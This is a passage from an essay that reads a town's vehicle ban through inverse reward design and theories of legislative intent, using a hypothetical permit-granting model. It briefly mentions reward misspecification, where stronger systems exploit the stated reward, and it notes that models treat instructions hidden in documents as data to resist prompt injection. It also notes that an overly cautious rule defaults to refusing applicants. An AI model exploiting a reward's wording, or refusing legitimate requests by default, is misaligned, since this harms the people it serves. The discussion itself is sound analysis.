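$\tilde M$ contains no lava, so two possible sets of aims that differ only in how they score lava lead to the same behaviour on its grass and dirt. Alice would therefore have been equally likely to write her reward function under either. The robot can learn a good deal about grass from that function, but it should remain as unsure about lava as it was before.

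Despite this uncertainty, a robot that maximised its average estimate of the reward would behave as though that average were certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore added a cautious rule for choosing paths. The robot samples possible aims from the posterior, finds each path's worst score under any of them, and takes the path whose worst score is highest.

They tested this on grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simple version, the cautious robot reliably avoided the lava and did much better than one that took the reward literally. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square. The cautious robot still mostly avoided the lava if Alice's reward used those measurements directly. Both robots did worse if a classifier first labelled each square as grass, dirt or a target. The literal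 robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because it had to work out Alice's aims from behaviour based on the labels, which had no simple relation to the raw measurements.

In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed, and some squares registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. The cautious robot went to the target on which both agreed. This test is closer to the park case than the lava test is, because when the council voted, things on wheels that carried goods were also noisy and dangerous, whereas the delivery robot has wheels and carries goods but isn't noisy.

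The researchers admit that a robot avoiding whatever it has not seen will also avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. They thought that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to doing better.

### The ordinance as a stated reward

Every term in the formula has a rough legal counterpart.

| Term | For Alice's robot | For the park ordinance |
|---|---|---|
| $w^*$ | What Alice really cares about | What the council wants for the park |
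| $\tilde w$ | The reward function she wrote | The enacted words |
| $\tilde M$ | The grass and dirt she had in mind | The park as councillors knew it, with cars, motorcycles and vans |
| $\phi(\xi)$ | Features of a path | Effects of a decision, such as noise, injuries and deliveries |
| $\pi$ | How she expects the robot to act on her reward | How the council expected officials and drivers to act on the words |
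| $\beta$ | Her skill at writing rewards | How carefully the council drafts |
| $P(w^*)$ | Assumptions about her aims before she writes | What a reader expects a town council to want before opening the ordinance |

Several habits of lawyers seem sensible on this view. The judges in *Heydon's Case* asked what mischief Parliament had been facing, which is a question about $\tilde M$. The canon that a difference in wording is deliberate resembles the way people understand "some of the apples are red", which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare to their method. Listeners conclude that not all of the apples are red, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Similarly, if the council banned "motor vehicles" from the square and "vehicles" from the park, a reader can infer that the park ban isn't limited to motor vehicles, because a council that meant only those would have said so.

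The method also affects how broadly to state a purpose. To turn the first formula into a probability, the robot has to compare the reward Alice wrote with all the others she could have written. If any of them would have served an aim equally well, her choice is no evidence for that aim. "Make the town pleasant to live in" is close to that kind of aim, since a council that held it might have passed many different ordinances. The comparison is a more exact version of the purposivist idea that the right purpose should explain both what the council banned and what it left alone.

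Readers can also infer an aim from several texts together. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets a designer write a separate reward for each environment, then treats them all as evidence of one true reward. A lawyer who reads the rules for the park, the square and the riverbank together does something similar, provided the rules share the same aim.

Easterbrook's 1983 rule and inverse reward design both start from the observation that an author's words are a poor guide to cases the author did not anticipate. Easterbrook concluded that the statute does not apply to such cases, which leaves people free to act. The cautious robot avoids them because it might do harm. The delivery company could therefore send its robot into the park under Easterbrook's rule, but the cautious approach may keep it out.

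Textualists would also object to the column headings, because they take the enacted words to be the law itself, not evidence of a truer version behind them. Inverse reward design looks for what the designer actually wants, so it is closest to intentionalism. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the underlying assumption that the designer implicitly knows the true reward, even though she may fail to write it down. That is plausible for Alice, but it may not hold for a council of many members.

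### The robot in numbers

Suppose the permit model considers three aims the council might have had: safety, quiet, and keeping out commercial traffic. Before reading the clause about quiet and safety, it gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. It then estimates how likely a council with each aim would be to write that clause. A council worried about safety or about quiet would probably write something like it, so both get 0.8. A council that wanted to keep out trade would more naturally have mentioned trade, so that aim gets 0.2. (All these figures are invented, and in reality a council could have all three aims at once.)

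| Possible aim | Prior | Chance of writing the clause | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Quiet | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Keeping out commercial traffic | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The posteriors come from dividing each product by their total, 0.62. They add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding.

The robot is slow and silent, so admitting it fits the aims of safety and quiet, but not the aim of keeping out commercial traffic. The clause has therefore raised the probability that a permit fits the council's aim from 0.70 to about 0.90. A model that simply weighs the probabilities should refuse only if wrongly admitting the robot would be more than about nine times as bad as wrongly refusing it. That seems unlikely for one slow machine whose permit the department can withdraw.

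The clause is equally likely whether the council wanted safety or quiet, so the probabilities of those two aims remain in the ratio of four to three. Which of the two it wanted doesn't matter for the slow robot, but it would for a silent delivery robot that travelled at the speed of a moped. Safety and keeping out trade would both be reasons to exclude the faster robot, so the probability that the council would want it out is about 0.61.

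The cautious rule that kept Alice's robot out of the lava is less useful here. Admitting the slow robot is wrong under one of the three aims and refusing it is wrong under the other two, so each choice has a bad worst case. If both mistakes are equally serious, the rule gives no reason to prefer either choice. If refusal carries no penalty in the model, following the rule always means refusing.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into this problem and found that a cautious robot needs a reference point for comparing its options. One reference point they tried was the robot's starting position, which would make a very uncertain robot stay where it was. Staying put is harmless on a grid map, but in a permit office it amounts to a refusal, which can harm the applicant. The best equivalent there is probably to issue a short trial permit for a single robot and send the parks department a question,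 because neither does much harm under any of the three aims.

The answer also depends on the invented figures. Someone who has watched councils protect local shops might say that councils usually give quiet and safety as their reasons. If the model accepts this and raises 0.2 to 0.6, the probability that the council wanted to keep out commercial traffic rises from 0.10 to about 0.24. The applicant can at least see from the calculation which number to dispute. But two decimal places can make a guess look like a measurement, and a model that already leaned towards one answer could choose priors to support it, just as it could choose a convenient level of generality.

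### Contracts that nobody can finish

Economics supports the case for reading official words as evidence. A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every possible circumstance, and economists have long accepted that nobody can write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that the same is true of reward functions. They call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, which have far too many possible inputs and outputs for anyone to score in advance, but notes that researchers have hardly explored the implications for these models.

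Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list several reasons why contracts have gaps. The parties may have failed to imagine a situation, or decided that covering it would cost more than it was worth. They may leave out a term because it depends on facts that no court could check. They may also plan to renegotiate later, or to let a judge with better information fill the gap. Sometimes one party notices a gap but doesn't mention it because doing so would reveal private information.

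Legislation has gaps for several reasons, but inverse reward design assumes that the designer did her best and missed something. That assumption fits a council that never imagined delivery robots, but not one that left a gap for the parks department to fill, or a councillor who kept quiet about a gap to hold her majority together.

Their best-known example, taken from earlier work on AI safety, is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. A human worker whose contract pays her only for moving boxes would walk round the vase. She knows her employer might charge her for it or fire her, that a court would probably agree with the employer, and that she would feel bad about breaking it. Lawyers would say her contract contains an implied term.

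A general rule against disturbing things would not help the robot. If the boxes held medical equipment that injured people urgently needed, nobody would care about the vase. But if the vase were sacred, even the patients might want the worker to go round it. The worker handles what her instructions leave out by predicting what the people around her would condemn, which changes with the circumstances.

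Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that learning a community's norms is a separate research programme from learning an individual's preferences. Norms are lasting patterns in a group, so a system cannot find them by examining one person's choices. This also limits how far the single-user method can be applied to statutes. An ambulance driver who enters the park to reach a collapsed jogger relies on something that everyone in town, including the councillors, already takes for granted, so she does not need to estimate this particular council's aims.

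They also draw on research about jobs in which some tasks are easier to measure than others. Paying teachers by their pupils' test scores leads them to neglect what the tests don't measure, so a school may do better paying them a fixed salary. A permit office could make the same mistake by scoring its model on decibels, which are easy to record, and ignoring whether visitors feel at ease.

### Lawyers' tools for reading instructions

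In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023) argues that AI developers should borrow from lawyers, because legislators and parties to contracts have always had to give directions for situations they could not foresee. He describes law-making and interpretation as turning "opaque human goals and values into legible directives". He emphasizes standards such as reasonable care, which people can apply to cases nobody listed.

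Nay cites an experiment that shows how much interpretation even a simple rule requires. Fifty-two programmers each wrote software to enforce speed limits, and the researchers ran all the programs on the same driving data. The programs differed significantly in the number and type of citations they issued. The programmers had to settle questions that a human officer settles without thinking, such as whether a driver who drifts over the limit twice in a minute has committed one offence or two. If speed limits require that much interpretation, two permit models could easily disagree about what counts as a "vehicle" without either making an obvious error.

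He also cites research by Pan and colleagues in which more capable systems often earned more of the stated reward and less of the true one. The problem becomes more urgent as models improve, because a stronger system is better at finding cases where following the wording doesn't achieve the aim.

Nay argues more broadly that public law is the most legitimate record of a society's values that AI developers have, although he concedes that it partly reflects who held power when it was made. A permit office can use his argument about interpretation without accepting this broader claim, because its model has to apply the ordinance whether or not it reflects the townspeople's values.

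Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, calls working out people's objectives and values from their words and actions "divination". He imagines a user who asks for the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on the day of the Indianapolis 500, when a room there costs $1,000. An equally good room in neighbouring Indianapolis costs much less. Whether the assistant should book the cheaper room depends on whether the user is going to the race. Boeglin says in The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Alignment* that every first-year law student learns what can go wrong when someone else carries out your instructions.

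He finds tools for divination mostly in the law of contracts and the law of agency:

- The relationship decides what to look for. An agent should follow the principal's instructions, read in light of what the principal evidently wants to achieve. She may put the principal's supposed best interests above them only in unusual cases, such as diminished capacity.
- Default rules fill gaps. American states have adopted a common commercial code that supplies terms the parties left out, and courts also read in a requirement of reasonableness.
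- An agent who should realise that an instruction has two possible meanings ordinarily has no authority to act until she has asked which one the principal meant.
- If a contract remains ambiguous, courts may read it against the party that drafted it.

Boeglin is also wary of treating past behaviour as the best guide to what people want. Social media companies choose posts by predicting what will hold a user's attention, and some studies suggest that people with gambling problems see more gambling content as a result.

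*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) illustrates an agent's discretion with an example. Someone tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail for up to $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. One carrier charges $95, and the postal service, which has had problems lately, charges $75. The agent may reasonably choose the more expensive carrier, because the power to carry out a task implies the power to make sensible choices about how to do it. A human agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50 herself. A software agent can't pay, as Riedl and Desai point out, so one of the things that make it safe to give people discretion is missing.

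Boeglin is right that these tools exist and that courts have long tested them. A permit model can use the advice about evident goals almost unchanged, and the advice about double meanings supports referring hard cases to the department. But contract and agency law mostly concern two parties who chose to deal with each other and can usually still talk. Reading an unclear text against its drafter makes sense when a company wrote the small print and its customer could not change it. Applying the same rule to every unclear ordinance would let applicants win whenever the council had been vague, regardless of what other residents wanted from the ban. Courts do often read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, but they do so to give people fair warning before punishing them.

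### What developers tell their models

Boeglin notes that developers use inverse reinforcement learning less often than other methods to fine-tune language models. A permit model is therefore unlikely to compute anything like the formula above. The leading developers also publish guidance on how their models should read instructions.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from businesses that build products on its models, then instructions from users. At the same level, a later instruction replaces an earlier one that it contradicts. Within this order, the document tells models to respect the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter, by considering the context and the goals the person probably has but did not state.

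According to Boeglin, OpenAI also has its ChatGPT agent ask the user for permission before it does anything of consequence. He thinks this is wise for now but will not last, because an assistant that keeps asking is not much use.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to a person's deeper goals and unstated standards. If a business that deploys Claude (an "operator") sets an odd-looking restriction, Claude should generally follow it if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason, as a new employee would. If an operator's instructions are ambiguous or conflict, Claude should look for the best overall interpretation.

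This charity towards operators resembles Henry Hart and Sacks's presumption that legislators are reasonable people with reasonable purposes. Anthropic also tells Claude that where the constitution itself is unclear, it should choose the interpretation that makes the document most coherent, taking account of the wording and of Anthropic's stated reasons and broader intentions. This method is closer to purposivism or Dworkin's approach than to textualism. It suits a document whose author explains its reasons at length and can revise the text at any time.

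Both companies wrote these rules mainly for customers, and the rules fit a permit office awkwardly. The parks department would be the operator and a clerk or an applicant would be the user, but the council would have neither role. Its ordinance would probably reach the model as an uploaded file or a search result, and both companies tell their models to treat instructions in such material as information without authority. This is sensible, because otherwise anyone could take control of a model by hiding commands in a web page. But it also means that, by default, a line in the department's system prompt outranks the council's ordinance.

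The companies also tell their models not to help people break the law, which should stop a model from obeying a department that openly orders it to ignore the ordinance. This rule is less likely to stop the model from obeying an instruction to read "vehicle" narrowly because the office is busy. The system prompt should therefore state that the model must apply the ordinance, that the ordinance prevails over the department's instructions, and that the model must report any conflict between them to an official.

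## Whether a body of many members has one will to infer

The formula for Alice's robot allows only one set of true aims. A permit model that puts the council in her place assumes that the council has one set of aims, separate from what each councillor wants. Legal scholars have disagreed about that assumption for almost a century.

Suppose the council has three members. Ames wants to stop vehicles from injuring people, Birch wants quiet, and Cole wants to keep trade out of the park. Each thinks the others' reasons are too weak to justify a ban. The ordinance passes 3–0. But if the members had voted on whether safety justified the ban, only Ames would have said yes. Quiet and keeping out trade would also have failed 2–1.

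This changes the meaning of the probabilities that the model gave to safety, quiet and keeping out trade. If Alice had written the ordinance, they would measure the model's uncertainty about her reason, and enough evidence would push one of them close to 1. No evidence could do that for this council, because even diaries that revealed all three councillors' reasons would not show which reason was the council's.

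### The case against a shared intention

In *Statutory Interpretation* (1930), the law professor Max Radin argued that several hundred legislators are very unlikely to have the same cases in mind when they vote for a general word. Mac Callum, in *Legislative Intent* (1966), recounts that Radin thought a genuine legislative intent was rare at best, and that nobody could discover it from the record of proceedings. James Landis replied to Radin in 1930 that "intent" can refer either to the meaning legislators intended or to their purpose. He thought an intended meaning, at least, was common and that the record would show it.

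Radin's argument is strongest against the idea that the councillors shared expectations about particular cases. Ames may have pictured a van, Birch a motorcycle and Cole a burger stall on wheels. The argument is weaker against the idea that they all meant the same thing by their words. Mac Callum explains why by imagining a legislature with one member. This legislator's words are useful to him only if he can predict how judges and officials will understand them, and he bases that prediction on the conventions of the language. A reader who knows the same conventions can usually work out what he meant without knowing what he hoped to achieve. The same should be true of three councillors who speak the same language as their town.

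Mac Callum adds that a legislator can be wrong about how people will understand the words, or about what will happen when they obey. If the ban sends vans speeding along the road beside the park, where children cross, the council was wrong about what would happen. A reader who stretches "park" to include the road, to make the ordinance work, corrects the council's judgment but departs from its meaning.

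Writers who sided with Radin often stopped talking about "intent" but went on discussing the "purposes" and "policies" of statutes. Mac Callum complains that they never showed why Radin's argument didn't apply to these as well. The complaint is fair against anyone who means a purpose the legislators actually shared, but not against Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, who attributed purposes to an imagined sensible legislature.

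Political scientists later added a mathematical argument. Kenneth Shepsle, in *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992), called legislative intent "an internally inconsistent, self-contradictory expression". He drew on social choice theory, which studies how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. One of its oldest results is that majority preferences can form a cycle. For example, a different council might have to choose between a full ban on vehicles, a ban on motors only, and no rule.

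| Member | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent | Full ban | Motor ban | No rule |
| A cyclist | Motor ban | No rule | Full ban |
| A driver, who would rather exclude everyone than only drivers | No rule | Full ban | Motor ban |

The full ban beats the motor ban 2–1, the motor ban beats no rule 2–1, and no rule beats the full ban 2–1. If the chair holds a vote on two of the options and then puts the winner against the third, the third option wins. The outcome depends on the order of the votes, so it would be odd to call it what the majority wanted. Kenneth Arrow proved more generally in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining members' rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a few modest conditions in every case.

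Textualists cite such results as a reason to rely on the words alone. But cycles require a particular pattern of disagreement, and scholars dispute how often it occurs. Gerry Mackie argued in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that most of the famous historical examples fail on closer inspection. A cycle also undermines only the idea that the council as a whole preferred one result. The parent, the cyclist and the driver must still have roughly agreed on what a full ban would forbid, or they could hardly have argued about it.

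### Acting on a common plan

The legal philosopher Richard Ekins thinks the sceptics have refuted only a crude idea of legislative intent, as the sum of what each member has in mind. In *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012) he starts from how people act together. Hardly anyone denies that people do act together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, which gives walking together and painting a house as examples, the dispute is about how to explain such actions.

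New Rambler Review's *The Best of All Possible Congresses* quotes Ekins, who explains group action by "a jointly accepted plan of action". Three friends can share a plan to paint a house blue even if one wants to sell it, one likes blue and one needs the exercise.

A legislature's members share a standing plan to make law by certain procedures, and each law they pass is a particular plan under it. Law & Liberty's *Who's Afraid of Legislative Intent?* explains that the standing plan continues as members come and go. Ekins finds a simpler version in a firm run by two equal partners, who act for the firm only when both agree, unless they adopt another rule. A council adopts majority voting, so even a councillor who votes against an ordinance accepts that passing it is the council's act.

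On this account, Ames, Birch and Cole share a plan to keep vehicles out of the park, and each accepts it for their own reasons. Ekins therefore holds that the council intended its words to convey a certain meaning, and that it had a hoped-for result only if the proposal included one.

Some critics doubt that Ekins achieves even this. Collins and Tan, in *Legislative Intent and Agency* (2024), note that he settles the content of the plan by asking what a reasonable legislator acting alone would probably have meant. They ask what connects this imaginary legislator to the real legislature, and how a reader could find out what that legislator would have thought. Ekins also relies on a shared intention to make law for the common good, which some legislators may not have. *The Normative Construction of Legislative Intent* questions whether theories that explain group intentions through those of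 individuals can describe a process that often involves several hundred people.

Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, accepts that some large groups have intentions but denies that Congress is one of them. His reason is that Congress lacks the structure of delegation that lets a corporation form intentions through its officers, not any problem with adding up members' intentions. A small town that leaves most policy to a professional manager may be more like a corporation in this respect than Congress is.

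### Reasons that belong to the group

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), defend group judgements that differ from the members' own. Their argument starts from a puzzle called the discursive dilemma. Suppose the council later considers a separate ban on robots. All three councillors agree to pass the ban only if robots are dangerous and the wardens could enforce it.

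| | Robots are dangerous | Wardens could enforce a ban | Pass the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Birch | Yes | No | No |
| Cole | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each councillor is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. The council accepts both conditions for a ban but rejects the ban. List and Pettit had already proved that any procedure for combining opinions, not just majority voting, will sometimes give contradictory answers if it accepts any consistent set of opinions and treats all members alike and all questions alike.

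To be consistent, a council must therefore sometimes overrule most of its members on a question. It could vote on the two conditions and accept what follows, and so pass a ban that only Ames supports. Or it could vote on the ban and reject one of the conditions that a majority accepts. Either way, someone who counted the members' opinions on each question would get the council's position wrong on at least one question. List and Pettit conclude that a group that manages its judgements in this way can be an agent in its own right.

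This gives the council a purpose as well as a meaning, provided the council has adopted that purpose through its procedures. Collins and Tan point out that even if every member of a university held the same political opinion, it would not be the university's opinion unless the university had adopted it through its own procedures. A council can likewise adopt a reason that some of its members do not hold. Cole voted for the ordinance's opening clause along with the rest, so quiet and safety are the council's stated reasons. Neither persuaded Cole, whose own reason, keeping out trade, is not the council's.

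Collins and Tan go further and argue that a legislature has a "rational point of view", a web of commitments built up through its procedures over many years. The intention behind a statute depends on how the statute fits with those commitments, and can differ from anything the legislators thought when they passed it. This helps with the robot, which no councillor considered. A review on the legal website Jotwell calls such cases the "no mind" problem, and a method that adds up opinions cannot handle them because there are no opinions to add. But a model following Collins and Tan would have to treat the town's ordinances as a fairly coherent whole, and the people who write statutes say they often do not write them that way.

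### What congressional drafters said

The best evidence on how drafters choose words comes from *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (Gluck and Bressman, 2013), which reports interviews with 137 congressional staff responsible for drafting, nearly all of them lawyers. The interviews took place over five months in 2011 and 2012, and each included up to 171 questions. Of the staff interviewed, 54 worked for Democrats, 52 worked for Republicans and 31 were nonpartisan. They came from 26 committees and from the two Offices of Legislative Counsel, whose professional drafters turn policy into statutory text.

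Gluck and Bressman estimated that Congress had at most about 650 such lawyers, so their sample included a good share of them. But the participants were volunteers, and they were older than a comparison group and had attended higher-ranked law schools. Gluck and Bressman did not interview elected members, who rarely write the text themselves.

Some canons turned out to describe drafting well. Under one canon, courts read the items in a list in light of one another, and 71% of respondents said that the terms in a statutory list always or often relate to each other. Most of them did not know the canon's Latin name.

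Other canons described drafting practice poorly, even though the drafters knew about them. Courts presume that every word in a statute adds something. 62% of respondents knew this rule by name, but 18% said it rarely applies and another 45% said it applies only sometimes. Drafters repeat themselves to be safe, or because a senator or lobbyist wants to see a particular word. In one bill that covered "medical service providers", drafters had to add "hospitals" to satisfy interested groups. A court that gave each term a separate meaning might conclude that hospitals were not providers. It might then exclude hospitals from another section that mentioned only providers, which is probably the opposite of what the drafters wanted.

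More than 93% of respondents agreed that a word should keep the same meaning throughout a statute, but they described this as a goal. Several committees may write different parts of one act with little contact, and 74% said that bills combining many subjects are less likely to be consistent. Only 9% said that drafters always or often intend a word to have the same meaning in statutes on unrelated subjects, which is a problem for any theory that treats the whole body of law as connected.

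More than half of respondents said that drafters never or rarely use dictionaries. "Scalia is a bright guy, but no one uses a freaking dictionary," one said. The Supreme Court cited dictionaries in 225 opinions between 2000 and 2010, compared with 16 in the 1960s.

The drafters thought much more highly of legislative history. For courts trying to find out what Congress intended, 92% called it useful, compared with roughly 70% for the canons. They also distinguished between kinds of history:

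- 71% rated reports by House-Senate conference committees very reliable.
- 69% said the same of committee reports supporting the bill.
- 12% said it of floor speeches by party leaders.
- 7% said it of floor speeches by the bill's opponents.

Committee staff write much of the legislative history, so they have a reason to praise it. But 79% of respondents from the Offices of Legislative Counsel, who generally do not write it, also thought it useful to courts. Their answers weaken the textualist argument that members vote only on the text. Some committees, including the Senate Finance Committee, vote on a plain-language description of a bill before anyone votes on its wording, and one respondent said that even the best members read only summaries. Most of the drafters still opposed purposive interpretation, and valued legislative history because it limits what judges can do.

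Their answers on delegation support part of what each side later argued in *Loper Bright*. Asked why statutes are ambiguous, 99% mentioned the need for consensus, 93% the complexity of the subject, 92% lack of time and 91% a wish to let an agency decide. Many insisted, as Roberts later would, that an ambiguity often does not mean they intended to delegate. A better sign was a power to make rules after public notice and comment, which 88% said is always or often relevant to whether they mean an agency to fill gaps.

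They also said they felt obliged to settle major questions themselves. That fits Barrett's version of the major questions doctrine, though Postell's *Does the Major Questions Doctrine Get Congress Right?* describes a continuing debate about whether it is accurate.

Manning (2015) found the survey illuminating but denied that it weakens scepticism about legislative intent. He says this scepticism has long framed the debate between textualists and modern followers of Hart and Sacks. He is right that 137 accounts of how drafters work do not amount to an intention of Congress, but the survey can show whether a particular inference from words to aims is sound.

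### A model that trusts the canons too much

The method for Alice's robot, when applied to statutes, assumes that drafters choose words by predicting how courts will read them. The survey suggests that they choose some words this way, but choose others to please a lobbyist, finish on time or get the last vote needed. The second part of the study, Bressman and Gluck's *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2014), reports that staffing, structure and process influence the details of drafting more than judges' rules do.

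This can change the model's conclusions a good deal. Take the bans on "motor vehicles" in the square and "vehicles" in the park, and suppose the model begins with even odds on whether the park ban covers only motor vehicles. If one careful drafter wrote both rules together, she might write plain "vehicles" nine times in ten if she meant all vehicles, and one time in ten if she meant only motor vehicles. The wording then raises the probability of the broad meaning from 0.5 to 0.9. If two committees wrote the rules years apart and never compared them, the second chance might be six in ten, because people often write "vehicles" when they mean cars. The same wording then raises the probability only to 0.6. (These figures are invented too.)

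The model should therefore find out who wrote each text and when. Congress is probably an extreme case. In a small town, one lawyer may have drafted every ordinance. Differences in wording are then more informative, unless she copied the park ban from a neighbouring town.

The model still has to follow a canon that its courts apply. If the state's judges presume that a difference in wording is deliberate, the difference has legal effect whatever the drafters had in mind. Scalia and Garner also argue that consistent use of the canons will teach legislators to draft better. Gluck and Bressman doubt it, because their respondents already wanted consistent wording and blamed its absence on the way Congress is organised. In either case, the model can apply the canon as a rule of law without claiming that the result shows what the council wanted.

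### What a model can infer without a shared reason

Researchers could test part of the sceptics' case by asking legislators separately, just after a vote, whether the new law covers a series of test cases and why they voted for it. If the members mostly agreed about the cases but disagreed about the reasons, that would support a shared meaning without a shared purpose. If they disagreed about the cases too, Radin would look right. The results would not settle whether the legislature has a mind of its own, because on Collins and Tan's account it can intend things no member thought of.

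For a single ordinance, the best evidence is a vote that distinguishes between the possible reasons for it. Suppose the minutes record that Birch proposed to exempt silent vehicles and lost 2–1. That vote would show the model that the council had refused to make quietness the only test. Victoria Nourse recommends this kind of evidence in *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy*, where she calls the usual objection "cheap intent skepticism". She argues that groups make decisions, and that readers should look for the meaning of those decisions in the legislative context rather than in imagined minds.

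Often there will be no such vote, and the model might be tempted to add up the councillors' private reasons case by case.

| At the gate | Ames (safety) | Birch (quiet) | Cole (no trade) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diesel delivery van | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse, 3–0 |
| The slow, silent delivery robot | Admit | Admit | Refuse | Admit, 2–1 |
| An ice-cream cart with loud chimes, pushed by hand | Admit | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse, 2–1 |
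| A visitor's silent electric car | Refuse | Admit | Admit | Admit, 2–1 |

The majorities keep out anything with at least two of the three faults. No councillor believes in that rule, and it would let in an electric car, which the ordinance plainly bans. All three voted for a text that covers the car, though two of them had no private reason to exclude it, so a model that relied on their reasons would override the text, which is the only thing they agreed on.

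The case of the van is easier because every reason for the ban supports the same answer, so the model doesn't need to know which reason was the council's. When the reasons support different answers, the model should rely on the words of the ban and the reasons stated in its opening clause, because the council adopted these together. The law professor Bernard Bell argues that official explanations deserve legal weight because the legislature has publicly given them, whether or not they reveal what its members privately wanted.

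On that view, the model no longer has to choose between quiet and safety, because the council adopted both, and it can ignore the aim of keeping out trade. The stated reasons still favour admitting the robot. If Cole wants to keep the robot out because it belongs to a business, he can propose an amendment and see whether Ames or Birch will vote for it.

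## Where an institution differs from a single user

A user who dislikes an assistant's answer can correct it in seconds, whereas Cole's amendment would reach a vote at the next council meeting at the earliest. Even if all three councillors had the same aim, that delay would remain, and the permit model's task of working out what the council wants would still differ in several ways from working out what one person wants.

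Some of the apparent differences between a council and a single user shrink when the user is a real person rather than an idealized one. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that methods for aligning AI with one person usually assume that the person's preferences are complete, never change and form independently of other people. Real users change their minds, want different things in different settings and take many of their preferences from the people around them. They may also share authority over a task with a spouse or a colleague.

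### Waiting for a correction

When a permit model misreads the ordinance, an applicant can sue, the parks department can write a clearer rule, or the council can amend the text. Only the amendment comes from the council itself, and it needs a majority vote and a place on the agenda.

Christiansen and Eskridge (2014), in *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011*, measured how long the US Congress takes to override the Supreme Court's reading of a statute. They searched committee reports and a legal database for overriding statutes, and counted any that would have changed the result in the original case or in later ones. They found 286 overrides of 275 decisions. The median delay was 4.64 years, but the average was 11.39 years because Congress overrode some much older decisions, including one from 1806. When Congress mainly wanted to correct what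 it saw as a bad reading, the median was just under two and a half years.

Congress responded relatively quickly in the case of Lilly Ledbetter, a supervisor at a Goodyear tyre plant. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that she had complained too late about years of unequal pay, because the deadline ran from each decision about her pay. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent invited Congress to correct the majority, and Congress did so in January 2009. Ledbetter got no money from the new act because her case was over. If a town took as long as Congress typically does to correct an interpretation, a permit desk that handled a hundred applications a month would decide more than five thousand before the correction came.

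These waiting times cover only the readings that Congress overrode. Congress left most of the Court's readings alone, and its silence is hard to interpret. Christiansen and Eskridge describe the Court's decisions on the main federal pension law as impractical and inconsistent, yet Congress has not fixed them, presumably because the banks and unions that care are evenly matched. Very few overrides helped prisoners or the poor. A user who reads an assistant's work and doesn't object has probably accepted it, but a model that assumed the same of a silent legislature would often be wrong, because the legislature may simply be deadlocked.

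Congress has also been overriding the Supreme Court less often. Christiansen and Eskridge count 104 overrides in the 1990s and 28 in the 2000s. They expected the number to recover, which SCOTUSblog identified as their main disagreement with the legal scholar Richard Hasen, whose study suggested that the decline would last. So far, Hasen looks closer to the truth. Roll Call's *In Congress, a bipartisan annoyance with the Supreme Court* (2026) reports that members of both parties have tried and failed for nearly a decade to change the Court's rules on what inventors can patent. It lists Ledbetter's act as the last direct response to the Court, although Christiansen and Eskridge count a later one in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

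A user who writes "no, I meant the other file" tells the assistant what she wanted all along. When Congress overrode a court's reading of a statute, it was making this kind of correction only about a fifth of the time. About two-thirds of overrides updated policy, and fewer than a tenth mainly cleared up confusion. In 1968 and 1974, for example, the Court held that cable television companies did not infringe copyright under the 1909 act when they relayed broadcasts, and Congress changed the rule in 1976. The change shows what Congress wanted in 1976, but it is no evidence of what Congress wanted in 1909, when nobody had a television. A model that treated overrides like a user's corrections would draw the wrong conclusion from most of them.

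Even a clear correction from an institution may not be followed. *How Courts Do and Don't Respond to Statutory Overrides* reports that courts often keep relying on precedents that Congress has overridden, and advises them to start with the current text. A language model trained on decades of court opinions could easily make the same mistake.

Users aren't always quick or reliable either. An assistant may have to act while its user is asleep, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that what people say they prefer can depend on when they are asked. Some institutions can answer fairly quickly. A small council might do so within weeks, and Christiansen and Eskridge propose that both chambers of Congress vote on a bill under a fast procedure if six justices have referred the question to Congress and committees in both chambers back the bill. The difference in delay is therefore one of degree, although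 a single councillor can't shorten it by answering for the council over the phone.

### Evidence that would help but is off limits

After reading the ordinance's opening clause, the permit model put the probability that the council wanted to keep out commercial traffic at about 0.10. Suppose the model can also search the town's email system. It finds private messages, written before the vote, in which councillors discuss how the ban will get rid of delivery companies. It then estimates how likely such messages would be under each aim. (These figures are invented, like the earlier ones.)

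| Possible aim | Prior × chance of the clause | Chance of such emails | Product | New posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.29 |
| Quiet | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.22 |
| Keeping out commercial traffic | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.054 | 0.49 |

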